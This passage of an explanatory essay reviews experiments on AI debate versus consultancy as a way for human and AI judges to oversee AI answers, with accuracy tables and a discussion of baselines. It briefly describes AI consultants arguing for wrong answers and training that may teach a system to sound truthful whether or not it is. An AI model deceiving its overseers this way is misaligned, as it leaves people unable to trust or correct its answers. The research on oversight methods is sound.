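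Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the mistakes in consultancy to consultants who obscured the evidence. In 46% of the mistakes in debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a better debater might have found. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no difference between debate and consultancy.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judges, used AI debaters, and found that debate helped both human and AI judges. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helps less when judges can see the story, citing Parrish's experiments as part of the evidence. Some of the benefit in the later experiments may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence for the judges, rather than from judges weighing arguments better. The judges could also understand an extract once they saw it, whereas a reader of the example essay could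 confirm that an opponent had quoted a toxicology paper accurately and still not know what the quotation meant for step 2.

### Debates about ten discoveries

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used topics that most people know little about instead of hiding documents from participants. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers, and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to one statement, the government banned the flights, and according to the other, it paid for research and then decided they weren't viable. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant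 read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose a statement before and afterwards. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Accuracy among the 92 people who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But average confidence rose more in the consultant group, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than in the debate group, where it rose from 58 to 68.

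The debate group's improvement looks large partly because the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. At the end, 53 of the 92 were right, and guessing would give a result at least that far from an even split about 18% of the time. Two further groups also provide evidence, because they read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Neither improved significantly on its own, but across all three groups, a total of 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That gain is smaller than the one in the paper's abstract, but it is very unlikely to be luck.

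Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then judged a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, but a test of whether this was better than guessing gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, and about 0.14 without it. This result neither supports the claim nor refutes it. Carro and colleagues also point out that this group ended up about as accurate as the group that judged the statements it had just read about. But the interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data can't distinguish full transfer from almost none.

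The choice of topics is another reason for caution. In all ten, the true general belief was that scientists had achieved something or were making progress on it, and the false one was that they hadn't. People who came to favour whichever debater said that something existed would have scored well without weighing the arguments. In the dispute about step 2, the truth could easily be the negative claim, that the additive does no damage.

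Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but it raised average confidence from 66 to 71. Majority voting seemed to work better. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their separate verdicts, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate.

### Claims about COVID-19

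People often have stronger opinions about a subject than most of those participants had about mirror molecules. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. They asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as one about how well homemade cloth masks work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds. There were 448 sessions of each kind. These were the percentages of correct judgments before and after:

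| Judges' views | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points. That figure is the gap between their final scores after debate (71.1%) and after hearing a consultant (55.9%). Debate itself improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points, but consultants made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges somewhat better. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, 60.9% of sceptical judges kept that answer, but only 39.5% of mainstream judges did.

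For sceptical judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points. A figure caption gives a p-value below 0.01 for this difference, but the main text gives 0.2 and reports it as not significant. The main text's value must be closer to correct, since a simple test on the number of sessions gives about 0.3. So there is good evidence that debate beat this kind of consultancy for mainstream judges, but little for sceptical ones.

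Both studies report enough detail to separate judges who started out wrong from those who started out right:

| Judges | Procedure | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten discoveries, main comparison | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Ten discoveries, main comparison | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Ten discoveries, all 324 readers of a debate | Debate | 35% | 16% |
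| COVID-19, mainstream views | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |

Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than a consultant did. Its advantage was that far fewer of the judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer. This could matter a lot for the example essay, because a reader who rightly doubts that a common additive causes a serious disease is more likely to keep doubting it after hearing from an opponent as well as the author.

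### Confirmation bias

The judges in those experiments didn't know which answer the AI system would have given. People who consult an AI system usually know its answer before they check it, and may then look for information that supports it. This tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes is called confirmation bias. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge an AI system's answers when they know only that it is right most of the time. The system was right 75% of the time in both experiments.

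In the first, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, then talked to a chatbot. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have done better by accepting the chatbot's original answer every time. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the difference was not reliable.

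Each person had one question that the chatbot had originally got wrong. On these questions, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < .001), although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Across both groups, people got 72 of these 192 questions right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer when the person asked. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer by combining what it told them, or both.

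The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to look up. The list didn't help, as the two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened among the people who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

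Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever some part of the AI's answer checked out, even though a wrong answer can contain many true statements. This could be confirmation bias, but finding true statements would make an unbiased reader more confident too, and people did move less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Ten people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer were also right 73% of the time, so seeing it doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy, though ten people give only a rough comparison.

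### When the judge is an AI model

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges on their debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and three other large models changed little. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models were more accurate than people mainly because they already knew many of the facts, which also limited how much debate could help.

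The researchers created AI judges with false beliefs by instructing models to hold them. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to keep its assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. The scores may therefore reflect how a model handles conflicting instructions.

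Elasky and colleagues found clearer benefits for some AI judges on programming problems and on puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. One model proposed a solution and defended it. A critic then said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with the same procedure without the critic.

They scored judges by averaging how well they identified correct solutions and how well they identified incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but scores only 41 out of 100 on this measure. The last column shows how often the judge, when it reached a correct verdict in a debate, had done some checking of its own:

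| Judge | Task | Problems it could solve alone | Points gained from debate | Checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 | 53% |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. In the top three rows, the critic was also better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two rows it was not, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairs of models are too few to show which of these two differences mattered more, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. In the two programming pairs where they tried adding a second defender of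 a solution, it did not produce the benefit that a critic did. Rounds of argument after the critic's first statement added almost nothing.

The two studies probably got different results largely because they asked different kinds of questions. A critic can name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then trace what the program does with it. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, but it could test a proposed rule against the example grids. A debate about supersonic flight gives the judge no way to test whether the United States banned it, so a judge who doesn't already know has to decide whom to believe.

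The opponents also had different roles. In the debates about discoveries, one debater always had to defend a false claim, whereas Elasky's critic could agree with a correct solution. A critic who must always object would give the judge less information, because the critic would object whether or not the solution was correct.

None of this explains why people benefited from the debates about discoveries when most AI judges did not. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. That would fit the results for people, who started near 50%. But lacking knowledge can't be enough for a judge to benefit, since Gemma-3-4B knew less than the larger models and did worst.

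### The dispute over the baseline

If a consultant is assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who trusts it completely will be right half the time, and almost any other procedure looks good by comparison. The AI systems people use choose which answer to defend, and many are right much more than half the time. Fabien Roger therefore proposed in 2024 that researchers compare debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

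Training an AI system on ratings from people who can't tell true answers from false ones may teach it to sound truthful whether or not it is. Michael and colleagues designed their consultant to represent the worst case of this. Assigning the answers at random also means that judges have no reason to favour either one before the arguments begin. Comparing debate with this consultant tests whether debate protects people from an unreliable adviser, while comparing it with open consultancy tests whether debate is better than listening to an adviser who is usually right.

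The COVID-19 results allow a rough estimate of how much the choice matters. Judges ended up with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended it, and in 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one. If those two rates stayed the same, accuracy would depend on the consultant's reliability as follows:

| How often the consultant is right | Judges' accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy of accepting every answer |
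|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |

The judges were right 70% of the time after debate, so a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would have served them at least as well. People who knew a consultant was very reliable would probably trust it more than these judges did, which would bring them closer to the last column.

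In July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people did better with any such procedure than with a modern AI consultant that chose its own answer. The later study of ten discoveries isn't such a test, because its consultant was also assigned its answers. But the choice of baseline can't explain all of debate's success. In Elasky's comparison, debate still beat open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, in three of the five pairs.

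In an earlier study of weak AI judges, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy. Judges did better with debate when the model they were overseeing was wrong, but worse when it was right. In Recchia's first experiment, human participants got the same benefit when the chatbot was wrong, without the loss when it was right. Hearing an opponent is therefore most useful to someone whose main source is often mistaken.

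### From the experiments to the essay

Zhang and colleagues note that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy, and the reader of the example essay is too. The essay's author chose which side to take, as in open consultancy, but the reader doesn't know how often this author is right. If the author is as reliable as a good reference book, looking for an opponent may be wasted effort. The evidence for looking is stronger if the author's reliability is closer to that of the consultants in the experiments, as may be true of someone writing outside their field about a disease with several possible causes.

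The reader will also have finished a long essay before hearing any reply. The debates about discoveries were at most 600 words long and gave each side equal space. Nobody in these experiments read twenty pages from one side and then a short objection from the other. Recchia's second experiment comes closest, and in it people grew more confident in the first answer they read as they tried to check it.

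If no opponent has replied, the reader can look for a critic. Elasky's results suggest that a single critique by someone who knows the subject could help nearly as much as a long exchange, although the judges were AI models and the problems had checkable answers. An AI system asked to argue against the essay might only list what could have gone wrong, as happened with two-sided explanations. A critic of step 3 who points to a particular item in the questionnaire gives the reader something to test. For step 2, the reader would be in much the same position as the people who judged statements about mirror molecules, 59% of whom were right after a debate.

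Those people also knew that one of the two statements was true, so a good case against one was also a case for the other. Real disputes often have more than two possible answers. Suppose the essay's author blames the additive for the extra cases of the disease, and the manufacturers' statistician blames the rest of a processed diet. The reader gives the additive a 30% chance of being the cause, the rest of the diet 30%, and something neither of them has mentioned 40%. If the author then proves that the rest of the diet is not to blame, the author has won the debate, but the probability that the additive is the cause rises only to 30/70, or 43%. That leaves a 57% chance that both sides were wrong.
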